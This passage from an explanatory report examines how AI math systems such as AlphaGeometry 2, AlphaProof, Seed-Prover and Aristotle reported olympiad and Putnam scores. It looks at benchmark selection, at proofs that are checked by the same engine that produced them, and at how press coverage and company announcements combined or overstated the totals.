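Scores on the harder shortlist problems depend on which problems are included. Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry 2 on 30 of the hardest shortlist problems that its language can express and that never appeared in the contest. ByteDance objected that this set left out many hard problems. It added the missing ones and merged a problem that DeepMind had split, for a total of 39. On this larger set, ByteDance credits AlphaGeometry 2 with 19 solutions (49%) and Seed-Geometry with 22 (56%).

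Including every hard problem is reasonable, since a system that can't take a problem as input hasn't solved it. But AlphaGeometry 2 may have failed some of the added problems only because nobody could state them in its language. *Seed-Prover* doesn't explain how its developers determined AlphaGeometry 2's results on the added problems.

#### Has anyone outside the companies checked these proofs?

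Neither set of benchmark proofs appears to have a published outside check. Problem 4 from 2024 is a partial exception, because it is one of the 50 benchmark problems and Joseph Myers marked AlphaGeometry 2's solution to it. Seed-Geometry's graded proof, from 2025, is of a problem outside the benchmark.

Chervonyi and colleagues' geometry experts praised the creativity of many solutions, but that isn't the same as marking all 42 proofs. Duan and colleagues had experts review a whole test set, which shows that marking on this scale is practical.

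One of the best-known claims, made by Chervonyi and colleagues, is that AlphaGeometry 2 surpasses an average gold medallist. They estimate that such a medallist would solve 40.9 of the 50 problems, and they report 42 for AlphaGeometry 2. If two of those 42 proofs were wrong, the score would fall to 40 and the claim would be false. The first AlphaGeometry's announced solutions contained one known bad proof in 25. At that rate, 42 proofs would contain 1.7 bad ones on average, though AlphaGeometry 2 uses a different engine, DDAR2, which may well be more reliable.

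That comparison also uses different standards for the two sides. Human graders decide how many points a contestant's proof earns, while AlphaGeometry 2's own engine checks whether the system has solved a problem.

### How other people repeated the totals

Most of the first news reports said that Google DeepMind had used more than one system. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) said that two systems together solved four of the six problems, and Scientific American wrote of two machines. Fortune's *Google researchers claim new breakthrough* (2024) instead described one software system that combines several AI models. A year later, NDTV's *Humans outshine Google and OpenAI AI at prestigious math olympiad* said of the 2024 result only that Google had achieved a silver-medal score.

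The opening paragraph of the press release for the AlphaProof paper, in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is less careful than the paper's abstract. It says that AlphaProof "has achieved a silver medal-worthy performance" at the 2024 contest, but AlphaProof's own 21 points were one short of silver. Two paragraphs later, the release correctly attributes the silver-level score to AlphaProof combined with a geometry system.

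News coverage of the benchmark repeated both the percentage and the assurance of rigour. In February 2025, Scientific American's *Google's AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math* reported that AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 84% of the last 25 years' geometry problems. It explained that the language model writes in a formal mathematical language, so its output can be checked automatically to weed out hallucinations. Readers would probably assume that a separate program checks the finished proofs, when the engine that produces them also checks them.

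Specialists sometimes made the totals sound better than the original announcements did. *Aristotle* says that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 achieved "silver-medal-level formal solutions" in 2024, and that Seed-Prover achieved "a gold-medal IMO 2025 score with formal solutions". ByteDance itself had announced a silver-medal score for Seed-Prover. The gold-medal score depends on including the late proof of Problem 1, and one of the five "formal solutions" it counts is the PDF of the geometry proof.

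### One total or two?

A single total is appropriate for showing how this entry would have placed in the contest. The IMO awards points for proofs, regardless of how contestants found or checked them. A student who solves the geometry problem with coordinates gets the same seven points as one who chases angles. Human graders gave both geometry solutions full marks. If Google DeepMind had left out geometry and announced 21 points, it would have understated what its systems could do.

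It is also perfectly legitimate to combine specialised programs, and Google DeepMind openly called its entry a combined system.

Companies and researchers also use the headline scores as evidence for a particular method. ByteDance said in its announcement that the result demonstrates the potential of combining large language models with formal verification. The geometry problem provides very little evidence for this, because specialised programs were already good at olympiad geometry, and Duan and colleagues' engine later solved the geometry problems from both contests without a trained model. Writing long Lean proofs in number theory and algebra was harder and newer, and the relevant score for that is three problems out of five in each contest.

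People who want to rely on the proofs also need to know how each one was checked. A company can serve all of these readers with one extra sentence. Google DeepMind could have written that its systems scored 28 points, 21 for proofs checked in Lean and seven for a proof checked by AlphaGeometry 2's own engine. Its 2024 post includes nearly all of this information, but spreads it over several sections. ByteDance's announcement also includes the facts, but its title and its claim of complete reliability suggest that all the proofs were checked the same way.

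### How later claims reported geometry

Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, set a rule for its 2025 IMO result that a problem counted as solved only if Aristotle produced a complete Lean proof without gaps or unsound axioms. It stated an exception in the next sentence: "We handle geometry problems separately, but still require machine-verified solutions." Its geometry solver works "outside of Lean" and uses Yuclid, an engine of the same kind as DDAR.

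The rest of the paper is less consistent. Harmonic claims "correct formal solutions" to five of the six problems, and later a "formally verified solution" for all but the last. "Formal" here has to include Yuclid's verdict. If each solution earned full marks, the five would be worth 35 points, the gold boundary, and the four without geometry would be worth 28, the silver boundary. Harmonic discusses those four in detail and says little about the geometry solution. However, the paper's reference list describes a public repository with Lean statements and proofs for Problems 1 to 5. If that is accurate, the geometry solution was converted to Lean, though the paper doesn't explain how, and Aristotle's result is stronger than the paper suggests. A reader could check this by compiling the file for Problem 2 and listing the axioms it uses.

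Harmonic also published Yuclid's source code, so outsiders can examine what "machine-verified" means for its geometry. Before it derives facts, Yuclid uses the drawing to find all the rule applications whose premises and conclusions hold numerically. Its developers also looked through small problems that the program had generated and turned several that needed auxiliary points into new rules. This is a sensible way to strengthen an engine, but each new rule needs its own proof.

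ByteDance improved its reporting in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), a paper on the next version of its Lean system. A table lists how long the system took on each 2025 IMO problem, from 16.5 hours for Problem 1 to 0.01 hours for Problem 2. The caption includes the sentence "P2 is solved by Seed-Geometry", which is enough for a reader to separate the results, although the main text still credits Seed-Prover 1.5 with the same five out of six.

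The same paper accounts for other details that affect a total. ByteDance reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, and notes that these proofs don't use `native_decide`. It also lists 15 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that the system solved, excluding those that a faulty translation had made trivial or easier.

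According to *MechGeo*, the developers of AxiomProver, Numina-Lean-Agent and LEAP each reported Lean proofs of all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam. These results need no separate geometry score because Lean checked every proof. But a total checked entirely in Lean is easier to achieve in a contest with less geometry. About 30% of the IMO problems from 2000 to 2024 were geometry problems. *MechGeo* took 31 plane geometry statements from PutnamBench, about 5% of that collection of 660 Putnam problems in Lean.

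MechGeo's developers report a kernel-checked proof of Problem 2, the geometry problem at the 2026 IMO. They present this as a result on one problem and give no contest score. They add it to their proofs of 43 older IMO problems for a total of 44. This total also combines different kinds of success, because experts had to repair 14 of the statements first. The developers explain this in the abstract, next to the claim.
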